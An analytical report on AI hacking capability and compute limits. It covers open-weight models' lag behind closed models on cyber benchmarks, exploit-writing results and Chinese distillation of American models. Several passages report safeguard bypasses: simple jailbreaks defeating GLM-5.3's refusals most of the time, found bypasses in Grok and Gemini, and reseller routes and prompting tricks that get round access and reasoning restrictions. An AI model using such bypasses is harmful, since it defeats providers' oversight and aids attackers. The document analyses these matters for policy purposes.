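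The amount of compute used to train these models is mostly guesswork. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-5.5's size, training data or methods, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. It was the company's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. For Mythos Preview, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed about $10^{27}$ operations, based on Anthropic's total supply of compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's jump in capability, notes that this roughly matches the long-run trend in training compute. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* separately guesses $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ for its successor, Mythos 5, and possibly for GPT-5.5 too.

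There is some indirect evidence that model size mattered. Leaks described Mythos Preview as part of a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models. In a statement quoted in the comments on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7, a smaller model, "lands on the pre-Mythos Preview trend" on the company's general measure of capability. If new methods alone had caused the jump, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. Later training probably also contributed, because the second version of Mythos Preview was better at hacking than the first.

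If Greenblatt's guess is about right, a freeze on new chips would not prevent another model of this size. An H100 performs roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second during training, so 300,000 H100e, or 2 per cent of the world's AI compute in January 2026, could finish a run of $10^{27}$ operations in a little over three months. A run ten times larger would need 20 per cent of that compute for the same period. A freeze would therefore mainly affect the models after Mythos.

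### Getting more from the same chips

Even with no new chips, developers could train better models each year, because the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. If it falls by two-thirds each year, a fixed stock of chips can do the work of three times as many after one year and nine times as many after two.

Threefold a year is at the low end of recent estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that nearly agree. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train a model to a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold, but for the compute needed to run models rather than train them. They measured how fast the price of using open-weight models fell, because competition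 keeps profits on those models low, and then removed the part of the fall that came from cheaper hardware.

Other estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess for training is tenfold a year, and Ho thinks the true figure is probably between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, about 60-fold. That figure comes from the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, with some levels given more weight than others. The median in the same analysis is 16-fold, according to Ho's survey.

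The highest figures measure how quickly others can catch up, so they are little help in estimating how quickly a leader with fixed compute could advance. Distillation can save a developer a great deal of compute, but as Ho points out, it doesn't let the leader reach new levels with the compute it already has. If American compute stopped growing, American developers would get the smaller gains, while foreign developers could still match existing American models with much less compute each year.

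A fixed stock might not deliver even the threefold gain, because some methods help only in larger training runs. Ho describes an experiment from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a run of $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the paper attributes most of the apparent progress in first-stage training to a handful of such methods. If so, more compute would account for part of the progress that seems to come from better methods. Ho finds this plausible but not proven, since the experiments used tiny models and the paper extrapolates very far from them.

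### Research uses compute too

The threefold gain also assumes that researchers keep finding better methods at the same rate, and they need compute to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so researchers have to try them in large runs. OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. But the company's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

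Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what this would mean for progress. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of current methods. Efficiency improves through experiments, but each improvement is harder to find than the last, so researchers need ever more experimental compute to keep up the pace. Once efficiency has settled into steady growth, the growth rate of the horizon is

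$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\,(1 + r)\,g_{\text{compute}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage growth in the horizon for each one per cent rise in training compute, and $r$ is the percentage growth in efficiency for each one per cent rise in experimental compute. Since $g_{\text{compute}}$ multiplies everything else, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. If the number of researchers keeps growing as it has at OpenAI, the same halving cuts the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

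Whitfill and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their methods and differ mainly in compute. The estimate was about 0.45, which means doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by 37 per cent. The two families fit the same line fairly well, although the gains began to level off in the largest models.

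The evidence is thin for such a strong conclusion. The estimate uses two families of AI models, and its tasks come from general software work, not hacking. Compute and efficiency also both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so the record can't show how one would have changed if the other had not grown. The model also assumes that experiments, rather than people or ideas, limit research. If AI systems could do much of the research themselves, they might find better methods without more compute, although running them also takes compute.

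### A range for the effect

Suppose first that better methods keep arriving at the same rate whatever happens to compute. If compute grows by a factor $c$ each year and efficiency by a factor $a$, the share of progress that comes from compute is

$$\frac{\ln c}{\ln c + \ln a}.$$

Epoch AI's chip data suggest that compute is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, compute accounts for 45 per cent of progress if efficiency grows threefold a year, and 28 per cent if it grows tenfold. The share is 100 per cent if better methods depend entirely on growing compute, as in the simplest version of Whitfill and colleagues' model.

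The table applies each share to two cases. In the first, a limit halves the growth rate of compute. This case starts from Opus 4.6's horizon of 3.2 hours and assumes that hacking ability depends on compute in the same way as software ability. The second case is the earlier example of 4.7 lost months of compute.

| Assumption about better methods | Fall in the growth rate of hacking ability if compute growth halves | Horizon after a year | Months of hacking ability lost in the 4.7-month example |
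|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on compute | none | 13.8 hours | none |
| Methods improve tenfold a year regardless | 14% | 11.2 hours | 1.3 |
| Methods improve threefold a year regardless | 23% | 9.9 hours | 2.1 |
| Methods depend entirely on compute | 50% | 6.6 hours | 4.7 |

Each month of lost compute therefore sets hacking ability back by between just over a quarter of a month and a full month. In the first year of a limit, the setback would probably be in the lower half of that range, because researchers could still use existing chips and apply recent discoveries. The setback per month would grow in a longer halt as those discoveries ran out. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that the slower compute growth OpenAI projects for the end of the decade would delay models with an even chance of completing month-long software tasks from 2029 to 2033. The delays were longer for harder tasks.

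Leading developers could also avoid much of the loss by taking chips from other users. Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The leading developers' share is already growing. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the world's total compute, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. If they can outbid other companies for chips already installed, a limit on new data centres could take a year or more to noticeably slow the improvement of their models.

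## How quickly open-weight models match the best closed models at hacking

Foreign hackers don't need the newest closed American models if they can wait for an equally good open-weight model, which anyone can download. In 2026 the wait has typically been four to seven months, and the models that caught up came from Chinese companies.

### Measuring the lag

A capability lag is the number of months between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and another group of models matching it. To measure it, researchers give open and closed models the same tasks. They take the open model's score, look back for the first closed model that did at least as well, and count the time between the two releases:

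$$L = t_{\text{open}} - t_{\text{closed}}.$$

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, performed at the same level on some tests as Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6, released on 5 February. The lag was 131 days, or 4.3 months.

This calculation shows how long ago closed models were at the level open models have reached now. It doesn't predict how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of benchmark results, gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, which passed the same threshold 4.3 months later. Nobody could have known in September 2024 how long that would take.

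Luck can also lengthen a measured lag, according to the same analysis. The first model to pass a threshold is often one that happened to score above its true level. Researchers usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to pass early by luck.

### Short tasks

AISI published its first public study of the lag in hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. The study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Someone with a technical background and little security experience could typically solve 18 of them. Eight were at the level of an expert with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

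At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been longer, at 6 to 10 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6. For this comparison, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined several benchmarks using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each model has an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, and the model's chance of success is

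$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}.$$

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results. Accounting for difficulty lets it compare models that took different tests. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a model's chance of completing a task from 50% to about 91%.

CAISI's older results support the longer lag that AISI reported for 2025. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, on the hacking-competition challenges in Cybench. It scored 40 per cent, while Opus 4, released five and a half months earlier, scored 47 per cent, so Kimi K2 Thinking was more than five and a half months behind on that test.

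### Attacks with many steps

Open models have more trouble with long attacks. AISI tests models on such attacks using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One range from AISI's earlier studies is a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

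GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which makes its lag on this test 6.7 months instead of 4.3. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore understates DeepSeek's lag on long attacks. AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the ranges as weaker evidence. A stall also doesn't show whether the model lacked a hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan.

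In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The first model to do that was Mythos Preview in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By July, the best closed models completed it in six or seven runs out of ten.

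Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. AISI found that raising the limit to 100 million improved results by at most 59 per cent, which would take Opus 4.6 to about 15.6 steps, slightly below Kimi K3's 17. The first closed model to match Kimi K3 therefore probably came out after Opus 4.6 (February) and no later than Mythos Preview (April). Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, which would put the lag at roughly 3.6 to 5.7 months.

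A real company's network would be harder to attack than this simulated one, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a path for the attacker to find. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once given initial access.

AISI has since built ranges with stronger security. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the latest Kimi model did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three of these ranges. Neither model completed the hardest range. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since its July study.

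### Writing exploits

Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. One possible reason, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, is that Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects.

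An open-weight model can be only a few months behind the best closed models and still be much less capable. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. But GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind on CAISI's combined measure, because the best closed models had been at its level in February, before their abilities jumped in April 2026.

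Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, closed much of that gap, scoring 54 per cent on ExploitBench in the company's own tests, compared with Mythos Preview's 57 per cent. The comparison is only approximate, because Z.ai's tests also gave GLM-5.2 three points more than CAISI's did. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in warnings about open ones, but Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, agrees that GLM-5.3 reached the Mythos level, though he argues that critics had exaggerated the danger of an open model that capable. Open models thus took about five months to catch up with the April jump, at least in writing exploits.

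GLM-5.3's exploits also work on real software. Developers of open-source programs often publish the code that fixes a flaw before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox.

By the time GLM-5.3 came out, the best American models were ahead again. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* reports 130 working exploits within a six-hour limit, compared with 247 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 293 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than both, so that test alone would show no lag for open models.

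CyberGym may now be too easy to show differences between the best models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the same problem in early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both models scored close to the maximum on many tests, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits.

### Why the figures differ

Epoch AI tries to avoid this problem with its Cyber ECI, an index that gives each model a single score for hacking and includes newer, harder benchmarks. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on the index, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

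| Open-weight model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network | more than 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 32-step network | 3.6 to 5.7 (estimate) |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | three harder networks | about 5 |

Lyptus Research found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models at hacking by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The length of hacking tasks the best models could handle was also doubling every 5.7 months, so a hacker using the best open model could expect it to handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

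The lag varies partly with the kind of task. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged further on the long attack than on the short tasks, probably because a long attack also requires planning and recovering from mistakes over many hours. GLM-5.3 may have come close to Mythos Preview at exploits but still be further behind on an index that covers other skills.

Token limits seem to affect the lag less than the scores. When AISI raised the limit on short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models. But a test that gives every model the same number of tokens doesn't account for price. Open models usually cost less to run, so a hacker with a fixed budget could run one for longer.

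AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, such as building tools to suit them, and it thinks its results slightly underestimate the models' abilities. An attacker who relied on one model for months would have good reason to make that effort.

The treatment of safeguards has a bigger effect. CAISI tested American models with their system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but ordinary customers don't get those versions. The safety non-profit SaferAI ran its tests with refusals in place. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 did turn down most of the openly malicious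 requests in a separate CAISI test, but it went along with all ten of the exploit-writing tasks that CAISI used to check for refusals.

For an attacker without special access, an open model that is five months behind may already be more useful than the newest closed one. The published lags measure how far open models trail in ability, and probably overstate the disadvantage of using them for crime.

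On the other hand, public benchmarks may overstate open models' abilities, because developers can see them and, deliberately or not, train their models to do well on them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark that CAISI had written. ExploitBench and CyberGym are public, so open models' scores on them could be inflated in the same way.

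Together, the measurements support a lag of about five months, give or take two. The evidence that the lag shrank after 2025 is reasonable but rests on few models, and there is no evidence since July that it is still shrinking.

### Hacking compared with general ability

Open models appear to be closer to the frontier in general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, on an index of general benchmarks, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because Raschka measures it up to the current date and no better open model had appeared. A lag measured on an open model's release day is therefore the shortest that its users experience, and it grows by a day every day until a better one is released.

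Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models in general capabilities by an average of four months between January and May 2026, less than the six to seven months it later found for hacking. The hacking lag seems to have narrowed, but the general lag has not. Epoch AI had put the general lag at about three months in October 2025, according to the summary in its *Open-weight models*.

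Part of the difference may come from which closed models are counted. Raschka counts only publicly available ones, which excludes restricted models such as Mythos Preview, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Developers have been more reluctant to give the public their best models for hacking than for any other subject, so including restricted models lengthens the lag most for hacking.

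CAISI's results also don't fit the pattern, since they put GLM-5.2 about six months behind in overall ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, but only four months behind in hacking. Z.ai's models may be unusually good at hacking for their general level, as GLM-5.3's later training suggests. Kimi K3 seems unusually weak at hacking for its general level, because it lags by 95 days overall but produced no fully successful exploit on ExploitBench. General benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how useful a particular open model would be to a hacker.

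### Why a release can't be undone

The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it, ban some of them, fix a weakness in its safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. Anyone with a copy can pass it on without telling the developer. The model card for *GLM-5.3* shows about 410,000 downloads in one month from one website, where other users have also posted 37 compressed versions. The model would therefore remain available even if Z.ai deleted its own files.

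Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, though they often don't need to. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's own protected models. The non-profit Far.ai did find hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, The Next Web reported, but those companies can fix these weaknesses for every user at once.

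National limits on compute cannot take hackers' tools below the level of the best open model already published, which today roughly matches Mythos 5 on AISI's newer networks. Limits can only delay better models, and an American limit on construction would take time to do even that. If open models run about five months behind closed ones, those released in the first five months of a pause would be catching up with closed models that already existed when it began. Defenders would have the same five months to prepare for those models with or without the pause.

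### Whether Chinese companies will keep publishing weights

The Chinese companies behind these models could stop publishing weights, or their government could stop them. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over what people did with the weights once it released them.

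A leading Chinese developer set a precedent by accepting that a model's hacking ability was a reason to delay releasing its weights, which are now public. But the two-week delay was short compared with the lag of about five months between closed and open-weight models, and Fasano and colleagues still found the safeguards easy to bypass at the end of September. Moonshot also waited to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, offering the model in October and the weights in November.

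The Chinese government has proposed going further. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies to add to China's export controls, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. Companies would need a licence to export other listed technologies.

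China's draft AI export rules cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not online access to them, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The rules exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offer simpler licensing for open-source exports. GLM-5.3 and the current Kimi models would therefore stay legal to share, and nobody could recall them in any case.

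A new model's weights are not public until the developer publishes them, so a first release that contained restricted technology might need a licence, even if a simplified one. Beijing could then refuse or delay a model it considered too dangerous or too valuable to give away. It is doubtful that it would do so to restrict hacking tools. President Xi Jinping has backed open weights, and China's AI rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic cyber misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web.

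China's list of controls on 23 AI technologies was still a draft at the end of October, but a requirement to register some transfers in advance took effect the day the draft was published, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's best open model, less than three weeks later, so the requirement did not stop that release.

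If Chinese companies stopped publishing model weights entirely, hackers would keep the Chinese models they already had and could still get new models from other suppliers. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and Raschka puts it about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability. An American open model might overtake those Chinese models in the spring of 2027. It might still be worse at hacking, because its developer could leave out the kind of training that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3.

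## How foreign developers and attackers draw on American models

An American construction limit can slow foreign hackers only if their tools depend on American models. In the earlier arithmetic, $s$ measures this dependence as the share of an American delay that passes on to attackers. Foreigners can draw on closed American models in three ways: using them through an online service, training other models on their answers, or stealing the weights.

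### Hosted access

A closed model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company operates, so groups without the AI chips to train or even run a large model can still use one. A Russian or North Korean hacker with a working account can use a new American model on the day it goes on sale. If a pause delayed that model by six months, a hacker with no other source would wait the full six months, and $s$ would be 1.

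A hacker with hosted access to an American model gets only the version available to ordinary customers. Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, programs that recognise forbidden subjects, and these block advanced questions about offensive hacking, as The Decoder reported. Anthropic also offered Mythos Preview only to chosen partners. Hosted access therefore gives attackers very good help with general programming but much less help with writing exploits.

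American AI companies refuse to serve some countries, including China, but they can detect only where a request enters their network. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory dated 8 September, describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that pass on requests for people in places the companies do not serve. These resellers charge a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Identity checks have a similar gap, because they show who opened an account, not who is using it. The agencies say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

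Monitoring can catch some of what those checks miss. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese developers of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its models. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might make in a few weeks. A single account could pass for a real customer, so Anthropic also looks for many accounts acting together. It can then close them, but this does little harm to a reseller that has others ready, and the agencies describe software that switches to another route as soon as one fails.

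These methods work best against bulk collection. The agencies' warning signs include new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit. A hacker who wants help with one intrusion sends far fewer requests and may show no such sign. The company then has to recognise the hacker from the content of the requests, but a defender testing a network asks many of the same questions.

The agencies want companies to share information because no single provider sees a whole campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already coordinate against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that Washington's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories. These controls probably make access slower and more expensive for a determined foreign user without ending it.

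### What a student model learns

Distillation turns temporary access into something permanent. A developer sends a strong model, the teacher, a large set of questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce them. If $x$ is a question and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

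The sum is small when the student gives each token of the teacher's answer a high probability. Outsiders usually see only the text of that answer, but a company that owns both models can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to all the tokens it did not choose, which hold much more information.

A small amount of text from an American model can help train a foreign one. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes this case as part of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

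A model's answers are more useful for distillation when they include the reasoning behind them. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, analysed more than 60 papers on distillation by researchers with links to the Chinese military. Cheung said in TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* that getting a model to give the right output is fairly easy, but teaching it the reasoning is much harder. This is one reason American developers restrict access to their models' reasoning. According to the agencies, DeepSeek got round the restriction by prompting models to explain their reasoning step by step.

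A student model learns only from questions that its developer thought to ask and the teacher model didn't refuse. The examples mostly show the teacher succeeding. On a long task, the student will eventually make a mistake that the teacher never made, and the examples won't have taught it how to recover. Its developer has to fix that by training it on its own attempts, which takes compute.

Distillation also cannot replace the first stage of training, which produces the base model. The agencies say the Chinese companies extracted "billions of tokens" from American models. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.04 per cent of the 27 trillion on which Zhipu trained the base model of GLM-5. Distilled answers can shape how a base model uses its knowledge, but the developer still has to train the base model. TechRadar states that distillation does not need the chips that Washington restricts.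 That is true of a small specialised model, such as one that a military institute might run on its own machines, but not of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Moonshot would find it harder to get access to Fable than to pay for it. Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model in July, cost $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). At that price, ten billion tokens cost $500,000, a tiny fraction of the $2 billion Moonshot had raised in May.

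If American frontier models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have weaker models to distill. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by whoever has the more advanced models.

### The September advisory and the charge against Moonshot

In their advisory, the three agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They call distillation "the critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it, and say it significantly shortens the training of a frontier model and lowers its cost. According to SecureWorld's summary, Z.ai collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning, and MiniMax redirected its collection to a new Claude model within 24 hours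 of its release.

The advisory is the most detailed public account of the practice, but the agencies published little of the evidence behind it. They say the Chinese government was "likely" aware, which SecureWorld notes is an inference and not a documented finding. They also say DeepSeek used the models on their list to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used those two for later versions, but it couldn't have used them to train R1, the model that made it famous, which came out in January 2025.

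The best-known accusation came on 22 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, when the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale and had also obtained restricted chips abroad. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. In September the agencies repeated the charge more firmly, saying that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

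Moonshot's defenders argued that K3 came out too soon after Fable to have been trained on it. Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes his post, along with researchers who called the accusation political and reckless. The dates rule out Fable as a source for most of K3's training but not for the last stage, since a developer can fine-tune a model on a few thousand good answers in days. Moonshot would have had far more time to learn from the older Claude and GPT models that the agencies also list.

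China's Ministry of Commerce said on 27 July 2026 that the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). Thinking Machines, an American company, did so when it used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of the training data for Inkling, according to Fortune. In talks with American officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitment.

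People still disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as calling it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

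The case for independent progress rests partly on K3's design. In *正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行*, a column in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, Hu (胡, 2026) compares distillation to copying homework and argues that nobody gets top marks that way. Hu cites Moonshot's technical report, in which the company says new ways of handling long texts helped make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Moonshot couldn't have got that gain from distillation, because a teacher model's answers don't contain its architecture. But a developer can design its own architecture and still train the model on another model's answers, and the agencies accuse Moonshot only of the latter.

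### Why Kimi K3 was weak at exploits

If distillation explains much of Chinese models' ability, it might also explain their weaknesses. K3 generally outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, but it scored less than half as well as the leading American models on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot had trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked answers about advanced exploits, so K3 would have had few to learn from.

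If The Decoder is right, the safeguards on American services also limit what foreign developers can learn about hacking. This explanation fits the agencies' account, in which the skills Moonshot took include software engineering and mathematics but not hacking. K3's own refusals can't explain the low score, because it helped with exploits without refusing.

But safeguards may have had little to do with it. Apart from Fable 5, the Claude models on the agencies' list for Moonshot all date from 2025, before American models' hacking ability jumped in April 2026. Those 2025 models could not have passed on a skill they barely had, with or without classifiers. K3 may have been behind in the area where American models had most recently improved.

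Another possibility is that Moonshot did not train K3 on hacking. A commenter on *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that K3 would fall short of Anthropic's Opus models on long tasks that Moonshot could not fully cover with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems that a computer can mark. Exploits are easy to check, so Moonshot could have set up such practice for them, but it may have put its compute into other subjects.

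Z.ai's GLM-5.3 supports this last explanation. The agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling American models too, and it presumably ran into those models' safeguards. But a month after K3's launch, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and Z.ai attributes the improvement to more training after the base model was finished. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model to write exploits even when safeguards block American models' answers. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 may have answered more questions about hacking than Fable did.

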